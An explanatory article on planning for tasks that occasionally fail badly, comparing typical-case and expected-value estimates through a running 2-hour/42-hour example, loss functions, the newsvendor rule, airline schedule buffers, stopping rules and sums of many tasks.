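# Typical-case or expected-value estimates: planning for tasks that rarely fail badly

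## What does an estimate mean when a few tasks fail badly?

In planning, an estimate is a forecast of how long a piece of work will take or what it will cost. People usually give it as one number, such as two hours or $3 million. That works well when the duration hardly varies, because every sensible way of choosing the number gives about the same answer. But in many kinds of work, such as software updates and house repairs, a job nearly always takes about as long as the last one did, and occasionally something breaks and it takes many times longer. A rare failure is an event like this, which affects a small share of tasks and makes each of them far longer or costlier than the rest. A planner who can give only one number can report a typical-case estimate, which describes what happens when nothing breaks, or a tail-inclusive estimate, which also counts the failures and can be very different.

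### Two hours, or forty-two

Suppose a task usually takes 2 hours, but in 5% of cases a failure adds 40 hours, for a total of 42. The task's distribution is the set of possible durations with the probability of each, here 95% for 2 hours and 5% for 42 hours. Any single estimate summarizes that distribution, and for this task the usual summaries give different numbers.

The mode, or most likely outcome, is 2 hours. The median, or P50, is also 2 hours. It is the smallest value that at least 50% of outcomes do not exceed, and P80 is the smallest value that at least 80% do not exceed. P80 and P90 are both 2 hours, and so is P95, because exactly 95% of tasks take no longer than that. Every percentile above P95 is 42 hours.

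That leaves the mean, or expected value, which is the average of all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 42 = 1.9 + 2.1 = 4 hours

The mean is 4 hours, although no task takes 4 hours. In an average batch of 20 tasks, 19 finish 2 hours below the mean, for a total of 38 hours, and one finishes 38 hours above it, so the differences cancel. The mean is also higher than P95, even though people tend to think of a 95th percentile as the cautious choice and an average as the middling one. A planner who allows 4 hours for a single task will be on time exactly as often as one who allows 2.

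These summaries also react differently when the failure rate changes. If the chance of failure is p, the mean is 2 + 40p hours, so a rise in p from 5% to 6% moves the mean from 4 hours to 4.4. The same rise moves P95 from 2 hours to 42. The median stays at 2 hours unless more than half of all tasks fail. Few planners know a failure rate to within one percentage point, so their P95 for this task is about as likely to come out at 2 hours as at 42.

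### A separate failure and an ordinary long tail

Most durations vary more gently. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) imagine 1,000 drives to work. The most likely time is about 30 minutes, but that is enough on only about 30% of days. The median is about 37 minutes and the mean about 40. The driver needs to allow 55 minutes to be 90% sure of arriving on time, and about 70 to be 99% sure.

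This distribution is right-skewed, meaning its extreme values lie mostly on the long side. The 2-hour task in the running example is also right-skewed, but it has two clusters with nothing between them, while the drives form one cluster with a tail that thins out gradually.

| | Mode | Median | Mean | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to work, in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (minutes) | 30 | 37 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
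| Task with a rare failure (hours) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 42 |

For the drive, each step up in certainty adds a little time. Budgets for large programmes often rise gradually too. In a worked example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, the median cost of a programme is $908,000 and the 70th percentile is $1,096,000, about a fifth more. For the 2-hour task, going from 50% to 95% certainty adds no time, but the next step adds 40 hours.

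GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* separates the two sources of variation. An uncertainty such as labour productivity has a likelihood of 100% because it always affects the cost, in the guide's drone example by anything from −3% to +5%. A discrete risk may or may not occur. In the same example, trouble with hiring has a likelihood of 15%, and it changes the cost only in the simulation runs where it occurs. These risks are mild compared with a failure that multiplies a task's length by 21, and some are not rare (late or defective material has a likelihood of 80%), but as in the running example, each has a probability and an effect if it occurs.

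A planner cannot tell which shape a distribution has from the gap between its mean and median. *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* (2026) reports that unscheduled outages on overhead power lines most often last 82 minutes, with a median of 103 minutes and a mean of 335.8. The mean is more than three times the median, compared with only twice in the running example, yet the outages form a single peak with a very long tail. About 93% of them end within 400 minutes, and the longest in the records lasted 15,752 minutes, almost eleven days.

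A smooth curve can also fit data that fall into two clusters. Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, studied an 8-mile stretch of a Chicago expressway on Wednesday afternoons and evenings. One right-skewed curve fitted the travel times adequately. Two overlapping curves, one centred on 19 minutes for free-flowing traffic and one on 31 minutes for congestion, fitted better even after a penalty for the added complexity. The congested state accounted for 84% of the weight, so the slow outcome was the usual one rather than a rare failure. Still, a driver on that road would do better to find out which state the traffic is in than to look at the average of both.

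The distinction affects how much people can learn from ordinary experience. Someone who has driven to work on a hundred ordinary days has seen part of the tail and can make a fair guess at the rest. Someone who has done the 2-hour task a hundred times without a failure knows a great deal about the usual 2 hours but nothing about the 40 that a failure adds. A failure in the records can also look like a mistake. The engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an outlier as a data point from a different distribution than the bulk of the data. It advises analysts to look for the explanation of every outlier and calls automatic rejection "particularly dangerous". In the running example, an analyst who deletes the 42-hour tasks as outliers gets a mean of 2 hours, which leaves out the failures the mean was meant to include.

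### Why durations lean to the long side

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that they have yet to see a strongly left-skewed distribution of time usage, and they are confident that nearly all such distributions are right-skewed. Part of the reason is that no task can take less than zero time, but there is no upper limit on how long it can take. Good luck can save at most 2 hours on a 2-hour task. Their extreme example is the poet Franz Wright, who spent six years on a five-line poem.

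There are also more ways for a task to go badly than to go unusually well. T-REX, a road and rail project in Denver, finished 22 months ahead of a schedule of about seven years. That is remarkable, but nobody finishes a seven-year project in two weeks. Plans usually assume efficient work already, so there is little to gain when things go well.

Delay can also lead to more delay, because work that runs late is exposed for longer to whatever else might go wrong. The Sagrada Família church in Barcelona was only 15% complete in 1926, more than forty years after work began, so it was still under construction when the Spanish Civil War and the Second World War came. Fast progress has no matching effect, because a project that is going fast has less and less time left to save. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compare this to a runner on a windy track. In still air, the runner covers 100 metres in 20 seconds,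 or 5 metres per second. If the wind adds or subtracts 1 metre per second, the same distance takes 16.7 seconds with a tailwind and 25 with a headwind. The headwind adds 5 seconds and the tailwind saves only 3.3, because the headwind acts for longer.

Actual times are skewed even when an estimator is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives the example of a project estimated at one week that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, as estimated, but the mean is 7/6 of a week, or about 1.17, because doubling adds a full week while halving saves only half a week.

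Rare failures are an extreme case of the same lopsidedness, because a 2-hour task can run 40 hours over but can't finish more than 2 hours early.

### The choice

For skewed distributions, NIST finds it "not at all obvious" whether the mean, the median or the mode is the most meaningful figure, and its handbook recommends reporting at least the mean and the median. A planner who can give only one figure has to choose, and the right choice depends on the loss function, a rule for how bad each possible error would be. People who give estimates seldom say which summary they are using. But there are good arguments for both typical-case and expected-value estimates even before considering the loss function.

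The plainest argument for the typical-case estimate is that it describes what will probably happen. The 2-hour estimate is right 19 times in 20, while the 4-hour estimate is never right. Someone waiting for the result, or planning an afternoon around it, has little use for a duration that cannot occur. *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* proposes using the median for power outages because the mean of 335.8 minutes far exceeds the most common duration.

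The typical figure is also much easier to get right. It depends on outcomes the planner has seen many times, while the mean depends on the chance and size of an event the planner may never have seen. If the failure adds 80 hours instead of 40, the mean rises from 4 hours to 6 and the median doesn't change. NIST gives an extreme example, using 10,000 random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with extremely heavy tails. The median of the sample was −0.016, close to the true centre at zero. The mean was 3.70 because of a few extreme values, as far out as −29,000 and 89,000, and collecting more data would not have made it more accurate. Task durations are probably rarely that extreme, but any average that depends on a few extreme cases has some of the same problem.

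One reason to use the tail-inclusive estimate is that the 5% of tasks that fail take up more than half of all the working hours, contributing 2.1 of the 4 hours in the mean. A plan built on the typical case leaves no time for any of the 40-hour overruns. Everyday experience does little to correct such a plan, because most outcomes are better than the mean. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates the share of outcomes that beat the mean for losses, and the same figures hold for durations. With a lognormal curve, a common model for right-skewed quantities, the share is 69% at a moderate spread and 84% at a wider one. It passes 90% when the tail is fat enough that extreme outcomes dominate the average, and it is 95% in the running example.

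The best evidence that this happens to real planners comes from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), which compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 IT projects. The estimates were typically for the "most likely" case, and they were accurate in that sense. The most common ratio of actual to estimated cost was about 1.0, the median was 1.0, and overruns were about as frequent as underruns. But the mean ratio was 1.8. In the worst case, a small job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. An average of ratios gives that job the same weight as a project costing hundreds of millions, so the 1.8 does not mean that total spending ran 80% over. Average cost in dollars was also well above the average estimate, at $14.7 million against $6.6 million, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of projects. The IT data fit rather well with what Bernhardsson called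 his pet theory about software developers, that they estimate the median decently and the average badly.

For some purposes even the mean is too mild. When tasks queue for one worker, a long failure holds up everything behind it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes this point about repairs in space, where a few jammed latches or failed robots can account for most of the delay although the median repair is quick. It uses a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gives the average wait before work on a task starts:

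W = λ E[T²] / (2(1 − λ E[T]))

Here λ is the rate at which tasks arrive at random moments, E[T] is the mean duration, and E[T²] is the mean of the squared duration, which gives long tasks far more weight. Suppose the tasks in the running example arrive once every 8 hours on average. If every task took the typical 2 hours, the average wait would be 20 minutes. If every task took the mean of 4 hours, the average wait would be 2 hours. With the actual mixture of 2-hour and 42-hour tasks, the average wait is 11.5 hours.

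## Which number is best for a single task?

Allowing too little time for a task may mean missing a deadline or keeping a customer waiting, while allowing too much may leave a worker or a machine idle. The best estimate for a single task minimizes the average harm from these errors. Anyone judging the estimate afterwards also needs to know how much harm each error does.

### Two forecasters who are both right

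If the task in the running example is repeated many times, a forecast of 2 hours is closer to the actual time, on average, than a forecast of 4 hours. The 2-hour forecast is exactly right on 95% of tasks and 40 hours out on the rest, so its mean absolute error is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 hours. The 4-hour forecast is 2 hours out on an ordinary task and 38 hours out on a failed one, so its mean absolute error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8 hours.

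Suppose the judge squares each error before averaging. The 2-hour forecaster scores 0.05 × 40² = 80, and the 4-hour forecaster scores 0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 38² = 76, so the 4-hour forecaster now wins. Both know the task perfectly, but one gave its typical duration and the other its expected duration.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast depends on the error measure. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process that produces the values and forecasts the true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. By mean absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The pessimist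 also wins, by a wide margin, when Gneiting measures each error as a percentage of the actual value. The optimist wins when he divides the error by the forecast instead.

The optimist and the pessimist are poor forecasters, but the statistician lost to them on some measures because she reported the mean without knowing how it would be scored. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster who has the same knowledge as the statistician but also knows the scoring rule in advance, and who gives the best answer for that rule. This forecaster ranks first on every measure, tying with the statistician on squared error.

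Gneiting concludes that a single-number forecast can be judged fairly only if the forecaster knows the loss function beforehand or is asked for a named quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile. A forecaster who knows the loss function can choose the number that minimizes the expected loss. If the request names a quantity, the judge can use a loss function for which that quantity is the best answer. Gneiting calls the common practice of asking for "some" forecast and applying "some" score "not a meaningful endeavor". He gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates by both squared error and percentage error, even though in general no single estimate minimizes both.

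### The mean, the median and the percentiles

Write T for the actual duration and a for the time the forecaster allows. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(T − a)²] = Var(T) + (E[T] − a)²

Var(T) is the variance, the average squared distance of the durations from their mean, and no forecast can change it. The other part is zero when a equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast under squared error. In the running example the variance is 76, so the 4-hour forecast scores 76 and the 2-hour forecast scores 76 + 2² = 80. The scores are close because nearly all the error comes from not knowing which task will fail.

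If the forecaster raises the forecast from 2 hours to 3, the absolute error grows by an hour on 95% of tasks and shrinks by an hour on the other 5%, so the average error rises by 0.9 hours. In general, raising the forecast reduces the average error only while more than half of all outcomes lie above it. The median is therefore the best forecast for absolute error, however large the failure is.

The same argument works when underestimating and overestimating do different amounts of harm. If each hour of underestimation does nine times as much harm as an hour of overestimation, raising the forecast helps as long as more than one outcome in ten lies above it, so the best forecast is the 90th percentile.

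Absolute error is easy to picture as money, but squared error is harder to interpret. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that squared error is equivalent to the combined loss from many yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 3 hours of work to the planner. A planner who estimates 2 hours, the median, will start it, while one who estimates 4 hours, the mean, will not. Starting gains an hour 19 times in 20 but loses 39 hours the other time, for an average loss of 1 hour per task. The loss from each decision is how much worse it turns out than the decision of someone who knew the outcome. Added up over every value the task might have had, these losses equal the squared error, apart from a constant factor. The mean is therefore the right figure for deciding whether a task is worth doing.

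The mean is much less useful for deciding whether a task will meet a deadline. In *How to think about task estimation*, the software developer drmaciver describes a job that consists of tossing a coin. If it lands heads, the job is done, and if it lands tails, the worker tries again tomorrow. The most likely duration is zero days, the mean is one day, and the 99th percentile is about a week. For a reward of $10,000, an average of one day's work is a very good deal. But a worker with a deadline two days away will miss it if the first three tosses are tails, which happens one time in eight, and the mean alone doesn't show that risk. drmaciver therefore responds to a request for an estimate by asking why the person wants it.

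### Counting hits

Many people judge an estimate by whether it turned out right. The corresponding loss function, zero-one loss, is 0 if the estimate is right and 1 if it is wrong by any amount. The average loss is the probability of being wrong, so the best estimate is the mode, the most likely value.

Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that for categorical outcomes, under fairly general assumptions, zero-one loss is the only loss function that always makes the mode the best answer. This is a strong reason to be careful with "most likely" estimates, because a planner who always uses the mode, whatever the distribution, treats a miss of ten minutes and a miss of 40 hours as equally bad. In the running example, 2 hours is easier to justify because it is also the median. But for the drive to work that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, the most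 likely time is too short on most days.

Durations are usually continuous, in which case a forecast has no chance of being exactly right, since no drive takes 30 minutes to the last fraction of a second. The judge therefore has to count any outcome within some tolerance c of the forecast as a hit. The best forecast is then the middle of the window of width 2c that contains the most outcomes. This is close to the mode when the window is narrow, but it can be absurd when the window is wide. If the tolerance is 20 hours, a forecast of 22 hours for the running example never misses, although no task takes close to 22 hours.

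In 2009 Gneiting did not know whether any loss function makes the exact mode the best answer for continuous outcomes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that none does, even for smooth curves with a single peak. The idea behind the proof is that two such curves can be almost flat and identical, yet one can peak at 3 hours and the other at 9. Any loss function gives each answer nearly the same average loss under both curves, so it cannot make 3 the best answer for one and 9 for the other.

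This matters because many estimators are asked for the "most likely" value, including those who estimated most of the IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. In *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen finds no practical way to check whether such estimates are systematically too high or too low, because people rarely know what share of outcomes should fall below the mode.

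### What percentages do to rare failures

In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, the most common measure was the error as a percentage of the actual outcome, rather than squared or absolute error, and 44% to 52% of respondents used it. This measure puts large and small tasks on one scale, but it gives little weight to a rare failure. A forecast of 2 hours for a task that takes 42 is wrong by 40/42 of the actual time, or 95%. A forecast of 4 hours for a task that takes 2 is wrong by 100%. Missing the entire failure therefore counts as a smaller error than allowing 2 hours too many on an ordinary day, and 2 hours remains the best forecast until more than 95% of tasks fail.

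Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual time has the opposite effect and makes 42 hours the best forecast. A 2-hour forecast is 2,000% off if the task fails, while a 42-hour forecast is never more than 95% off.

| Average loss in the running example | Forecast 2 h | Forecast 4 h | Forecast 42 h | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misses | 5% | 100% | 95% | 2 h |
| Absolute error (hours) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 38 | 2 h |
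| Squared error | 80 | 76 | 1,520 | 4 h |
| Error as a share of actual time | 5% | 99.5% | 1,900% | 2 h |
| Error as a share of forecast | 100% | 95% | 90% | 42 h |

Percentage error has one legitimate use, which is evaluating estimates of the most likely effort. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, show that these estimates have the lowest error as a share of actual effort if effort roughly follows a lognormal curve, which they consider a reasonable assumption for much software work. This does not contradict Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, whose result concerns a loss function that would work for every smooth single-peaked curve. But percentage error is the wrong measure for estimates of the median or the mean, and a lognormal curve poorly describes a task that takes either 2 hours or 42.

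Measures of average overrun have a similar problem. A common one subtracts the estimate from the actual effort, divides by the actual effort, and averages the result over all tasks. Jørgensen shows that this makes correct estimates of the mean look too high. In 10,000 simulated runs of a project with a mean of 236 work-hours, a median of 209 and a mode of 162, an estimator who gave the true mean appeared to have overestimated by 28%. The estimate with no apparent bias was about 185 hours, between the mode and the median. The effect is far larger in the running example, where a planner who answers 4 hours gets the total time right over many tasks but appears to overestimate by about 90%, while one who answers 2.1 hours appears to have no bias. Jørgensen proposes dividing by the estimate instead, which brings the average overrun to zero when the estimate is the true mean.

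That is the same division that made 42 hours the best forecast in the table. Again, there is no contradiction, because an overrun measure lets positive and negative errors cancel, while the judge in the table ignores their sign. Still, an organization could easily pick one of these measures for convenience and end up encouraging estimates that nobody wanted.

### How much padding to add

A planner usually has a more direct way to find the loss function, which is to ask what an hour of error costs in each direction. Let s be the cost of each hour by which the plan falls short and w the cost of each hour wasted because the task finished early. Let F(a) be the share of tasks that take no longer than a hours. If the planner allows one more hour, it goes to waste on the share F(a) of tasks that were already going to finish in time, and it saves an hour of lateness on the rest. (This is exact for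 very small steps.) The extra time is worth adding as long as the saving is larger:

s × (1 − F(a)) > w × F(a)

The two sides are equal when

F(a) = s / (s + w)

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, and the best allowance is the corresponding percentile. If a late minute is as bad as a wasted one, the ratio is 0.5 and the best allowance is the median. For the drive to work, a driver who minds a late minute nine times as much as an early one has a ratio of 0.9 and should allow 55 minutes. At 99 to 1, the driver should allow about 70 minutes. Allowing only the most likely time, 30 minutes, would make sense only if an early minute were more than twice as bad as a late one, and few commuters would accept that.

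Economists and engineers know this as the newsvendor rule. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 7*, trace it to a 1946 US Navy report by Morse and Kimball, which the Navy at first kept secret. The report describes a newsboy who buys papers for 2 cents and sells them for 3 without knowing how many customers will come. An unsold paper loses 2 cents and a missed sale loses 1 cent of profit, so the critical ratio is 1/3, and the newsboy should stock fewer papers than he expects to sell. Morse and Kimball did not state the general formula. In 1976 Britney applied the rule to the activities in a project, assuming that when one activity finishes early, the next still waits for its scheduled start, because without some assumption like that, finishing early wastes little.

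In the running example, F(a) jumps to 0.95 at 2 hours and stays there until it reaches 1 at 42 hours. Each hour of padding between those points is therefore wasted on 95% of tasks and helps on the other 5%. Because these odds are the same for every hour, either all 40 hours are worth adding or none are. The planner should add all 40 if being an hour short is more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as wasting an hour, and should otherwise add nothing.

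The table shows the average cost per task when an hour wasted costs 1 unit.

| Cost of an hour short | No padding (allow 2 h) | Pad to the mean (allow 4 h) | Full padding (allow 42 h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 20 | 20.9 | 38 |
| 19 units | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 30 units | 60 | 58.9 | 38 |

Padding to the mean is never the best choice here, except at exactly 19 to 1, where it ties with every other allowance from 2 to 42 hours. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) breaks such ties by taking the smallest answer, which would be 2 hours, but this is only a convention.

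The threshold depends only on the chance of failure, not on the size of the failure. Whether a failure adds 4 hours or 400, the planner should cover all of it above 19 to 1 and none of it below, because a larger failure does proportionally more damage but also takes proportionally more padding to cover. At a 1% chance of failure the threshold is 99 to 1, and at 10% it is 9 to 1.

This makes the rule, like P95, very sensitive to the failure rate. Suppose an hour short is 20 times as bad as an hour wasted. The planner should add 40 hours at a failure rate of 5%, but none at 4%, where the threshold is 24. A wrong choice near the threshold does fairly little harm, though. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) includes a short proof of the newsvendor rule that also gives the extra loss from departing from it. This loss is (s + w) times the area between the curve F(a) and the critical ratio,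 measured from the best allowance to the chosen one. With a true failure rate of 5% and a ratio of 20 to 1, that area is a strip 40 hours long and only about 0.0024 high. A planner who adds no padding loses 40 units on average instead of 38. At 100 to 1, the same decision would lose 200 units instead of 38.

So most planners can choose a number without a precise failure rate, as long as their costs are clearly on one side of the threshold, and often they are. A technician who can start another job after 2 hours wastes almost nothing when nothing fails, so blocking out a long window with the customer may be sensible even if lateness is only moderately expensive. If a hired crane would stand idle, each wasted hour costs money, and the case for padding is much weaker.

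Sometimes lateness carries a fixed penalty, as when a ship sails without the cargo. Padding of 39 hours then achieves nothing, because a task that fails will still be late. Covering all 40 hours wastes 0.95 × 40 = 38 hours on average and avoids the penalty on 5% of tasks, so it is worthwhile only if missing the ship is worse than wasting 38/0.05 = 760 hours. The total is the same for 40 hours of lateness if each late hour is 19 times as bad as a wasted one. For a task with only two possible durations, a fixed penalty and an hourly penalty lead to the same decision whenever they add up to the same amount.

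A planner may also ignore the costs and aim to finish on time in, say, 95% of cases. An allowance of 2 hours meets that target exactly. Baker and Trietsch warn that when only the share of late jobs counts, such targets can leave a few jobs extremely late. A percentile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are, whereas the conditional tail expectation averages them.

The calculation minimizes average cost. *The Critical Ratio Rule*, an appendix to the textbook *Principles of Sequencing and Scheduling*, defends that aim by arguing that it gives the lowest long-run cost in a repeating operation. A planner who faces the task once and could not absorb the loss may want to give the bad outcome more weight.

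### When each further hour costs more

Most people would not choose all-or-nothing padding. One reason may be that the last hour of a delay does more harm than the first. Passengers hardly notice a flight that lands 5 minutes late, but a 3-hour delay ruins connections and plans. *Airline Schedule Buffers and Flight Delays* (Brueckner, Czerny and Gaggero, 2020) includes this increasing harm in a model with the same two-outcome structure as the running example.

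In the model, an undisturbed flight takes a time m. With probability p a disruption adds a time e. The airline schedules the flight to last m + b, where b is the buffer. A flight that arrives late costs x times the square of the lateness, and one that arrives early costs y times the square of the earliness. The airline also pays c_f for each unit of scheduled flight time, mostly for fuel and crew, and c_g for each unit of scheduled ground time, mostly for gate rental. Since its lease on the aircraft covers a fixed period, every minute it adds to the flight comes out of the time on the ground, and the net price of a minute of buffer is c_f − c_g. The airline chooses b to minimize

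(1 − p) y b² + p x (e − b)² + (c_f − c_g) b

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best buffer:

b* = p x e / (p x + (1 − p) y) − (c_f − c_g) / (2 [p x + (1 − p) y])

The first term is a fraction of the disruption, and the second reduces it to account for the cost of scheduled flight time. Brueckner and colleagues assume that flight time costs more than ground time, that lateness is worse than earliness, and that the result is positive. The buffer grows with the probability and size of the disruption and with the cost of lateness. It shrinks as earliness or flight time costs more.

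Put the running example into the formula, with p = 0.05 and e = 40 hours, and suppose that flight and ground time cost the same, so that the second term disappears. If earliness and lateness are equally bad, the buffer is 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours. Adding the usual 2 hours gives an allowance of 4 hours, the mean, as it must, since the loss is then plain squared error. If lateness is four times as bad as earliness, the buffer is

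0.05 × 4 × 40 / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 8 / 1.15 ≈ 7 hours

With linear costs, the best choice at a ratio of 4 to 1 is no padding. At 19 to 1, every amount of padding from 0 to 40 hours is equally good with linear costs, but with squared costs the best amount is exactly 20 hours.

The difference comes from how each added hour of padding changes the expected penalty. With linear penalties, each hour adds the same penalty for being early and removes the same penalty for being late as the hour before. With squared penalties, the first hour adds the least, because being one hour early is a small nuisance, and removes the most, because it eliminates the fortieth and worst hour of lateness. If earliness and lateness are penalized equally, the first hour adds 0.95 units on average and removes 3.95. The second adds 2.85 and removes 3.85. The third would add 4.75 and remove only 3.75, so the airline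 stops after two.

The best buffer is always less than 40 hours. Near 40, the remaining lateness is so short that removing it has almost no benefit, while the flight would arrive nearly 40 hours early on every ordinary day. A disrupted flight is therefore always late in this model. Padding shortens the delay, but the chance of lateness stays at p however much lateness costs the airline. An airline that cares about its on-time record rather than the length of delays has a different loss function and would need a different buffer.

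The cost of flight time can change the best buffer considerably. If lateness still costs four times as much as earliness, y = 1, and each scheduled hour in the air costs 4 units more than an hour on the ground, the buffer falls from about 7 hours to 5.2. If the difference is 16 units or more, the buffer disappears.

Brueckner and colleagues also let the disruption happen on the ground, during the turnaround between two flights. If nothing goes wrong, the plane then waits for its scheduled departure and arrives on time, so no passenger suffers from an early arrival. The airline pays only the steady price of ground time, while lateness still costs the square of its length. The best buffer is

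b_g = e_g − c_g / (2 q x)

where e_g is the length of the ground disruption and q is its probability. With a 5% chance of a 40-hour disruption and c_g and x both equal to 1, the buffer is 30 hours, compared with 2 in the flight example with equal penalties. The risk is the same in both cases. Ground padding is so much larger because its cost rises steadily instead of with the square. Where extra waiting bothers nobody, as for a parcel that can sit in a depot, this may be the better model.

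When an aircraft has a second flight after the first, the best buffer for the first flight stays the same. The airline protects the second flight with extra ground time, which is cheaper, and a buffer in that flight's schedule.

Ehm and colleagues generalize the flight result. Suppose overestimates and underestimates are penalized at different rates. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best estimate is a percentile. If it grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is an expectile, a kind of mean that gives extra weight to outcomes on the more heavily penalized side. The 9-hour allowance in the example with 4-to-1 penalties is an expectile. Unlike a percentile, it responds to the size of the failure. If the failure added 80 hours instead of 40, the padding would double from 7 hours to 14, while P95 would stay at 2 hours.

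Squared costs are a convenient assumption, which Brueckner and colleagues say they chose to make the problem nonlinear. Real costs probably rise less smoothly, jumping when passengers miss connections or crews reach their time limits. Still, actual schedules give the model some support. The same researchers' earlier work on US flight data found larger buffers on flights whose times had varied more. Instead of looking for an exact curve, most planners would probably do better to ask whether the fortieth hour of delay is much worse than the first. If it is, some padding is likely to be worthwhile even when covering the whole failure is not.

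### Stopping a task that has gone wrong

So far, every task has run to the end. In practice someone can often stop it. If the planner in the running example abandons any task that is still unfinished after 10 hours, the mean time spent falls from 4 hours to

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4 hours

This also makes the workload much steadier, because the variance drops from 76 to about 3. However, 5% of tasks never get done. The average time spent is 2.4 hours per task started, or about 2.5 hours (2.4/0.95) per task finished.

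After 10 hours, a failed task needs another 32, so stopping is right if finishing the task is worth less than those 32 hours. The 10 hours already spent do not matter, nor does the 5% failure rate, because the failure has already happened. A planner who can recognize the failure at the 2-hour mark should decide then, since a task that is not worth another 32 hours is not worth another 40. Stopping at 2 hours also lowers the mean to 2 hours. A 10-hour limit makes sense only when it takes that long to tell a failure from an ordinary delay, or when some slow tasks finish between 2 and 10 hours.

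The option to stop can change whether a task is worth starting. A task worth 3 hours of work was not worth starting when it took 4 hours on average. With the 10-hour limit, the planner spends 2.4 hours on average and gets the benefit 95% of the time, which is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 hours, so starting the task gains 0.45 hours on average. drmaciver makes the same argument about software projects. If an unlikely problem would show up in the first day or two, and the team could then drop the project, the team barely needs to consider that problem when deciding whether to begin. For such decisions, the typical-case estimate may be closer to the truth than the mean of the full distribution.

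The argument depends on the failure being recoverable. A crew cannot abandon a flight halfway across an ocean, and a company that stops halfway through moving its customer records to a new system may be worse off than if it had never started. Cleaning up after an abandoned task can also take time. If it takes 6 hours, the mean rises from 2.4 to 2.7 hours.

Suppose a worker can roll back a failed software update and try again, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failure. With the 10-hour limit, every update then gets done, in about 2.5 hours on average. But if the cause of the failure lies in the machine, the second attempt fails too. A worker who gives up after 10 hours, starts again and then has to see the task through spends 52 hours on it. The mean over all tasks is then 4.5 hours, which is worse than never stopping.

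Stopping also doesn't help the person who needs the result. They will still go without it one time in 20, and padding doesn't help with a task that nobody will finish. Baker and Trietsch describe how a workshop can end up abandoning jobs unintentionally. If it measures its performance by the share of jobs that are late, nobody has a reason to finish a job once it counts as late, even though the customer is still waiting and the damage grows every day. Its records can also mislead the next planner. If they list an abandoned task as 10 hours of work, the recorded average is 2.4 hours, although finishing every task would take an average of 4.

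## What happens when many tasks are added together?

For a single task, the choice between 2 hours and 4 depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. But when a planner needs the total for a long list of tasks, only expected-value estimates reliably add up to the right answer. Suppose a worker does the task in the running example 20 times, and the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another. The typical-case estimates add up to 40 hours, but the worker will finish in that time only if nothing fails, which happens 36% of the time. The expected-value estimates add up to 80 hours, which is the average total.

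### Why means add

Imagine someone who does task A and then task B every day for 100 days, and writes the two times in two columns. There are two ways to work out the average daily total. One is to add the two times for each day and average the 100 totals. The other is to average each column and add the two averages. Both divide the same grand total by 100, so they always agree:

E[A + B] = E[A] + E[B]

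This is true for any two distributions, however skewed. It is true even when a bad day for A tends to be a bad day for B, because shuffling one column would not change either average.

The percentiles of a total do depend on which task times occur together. In the running example, the P95 of one task is 2 hours. Two independent tasks both go well only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the P95 of their total time is 44 hours, even though their individual P95s add up to 4 hours.

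The median total stays at 2 hours per task up to 13 tasks, where it is 26 hours and the chance that none fails is still 51%. With 14 tasks, at least one failure is more likely than not, and the median total jumps to 68 hours. That is higher than the mean of 56 hours, even though the most extreme totals are still on the high side.

Adding very high percentiles of individual tasks gives a total that is too large. Each task has a P99 of 42 hours, so adding the P99s of 20 tasks gives 840 hours, which would require every task to fail. The P99 of the actual total is 200 hours. A project that pads each task separately can therefore reserve far more time than it needs, which is the main argument for letting tasks share a buffer.

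### From 20 tasks to 200

The full distribution for 20 tasks is short enough to write out.

| Failures among 20 tasks | Total time (hours) | Probability | Probability of this total or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 80 | 37.7% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 120 | 18.9% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 160 | 6.0% | 98.4% |
| 4 or more | 200 or more | 1.6% | 100% |

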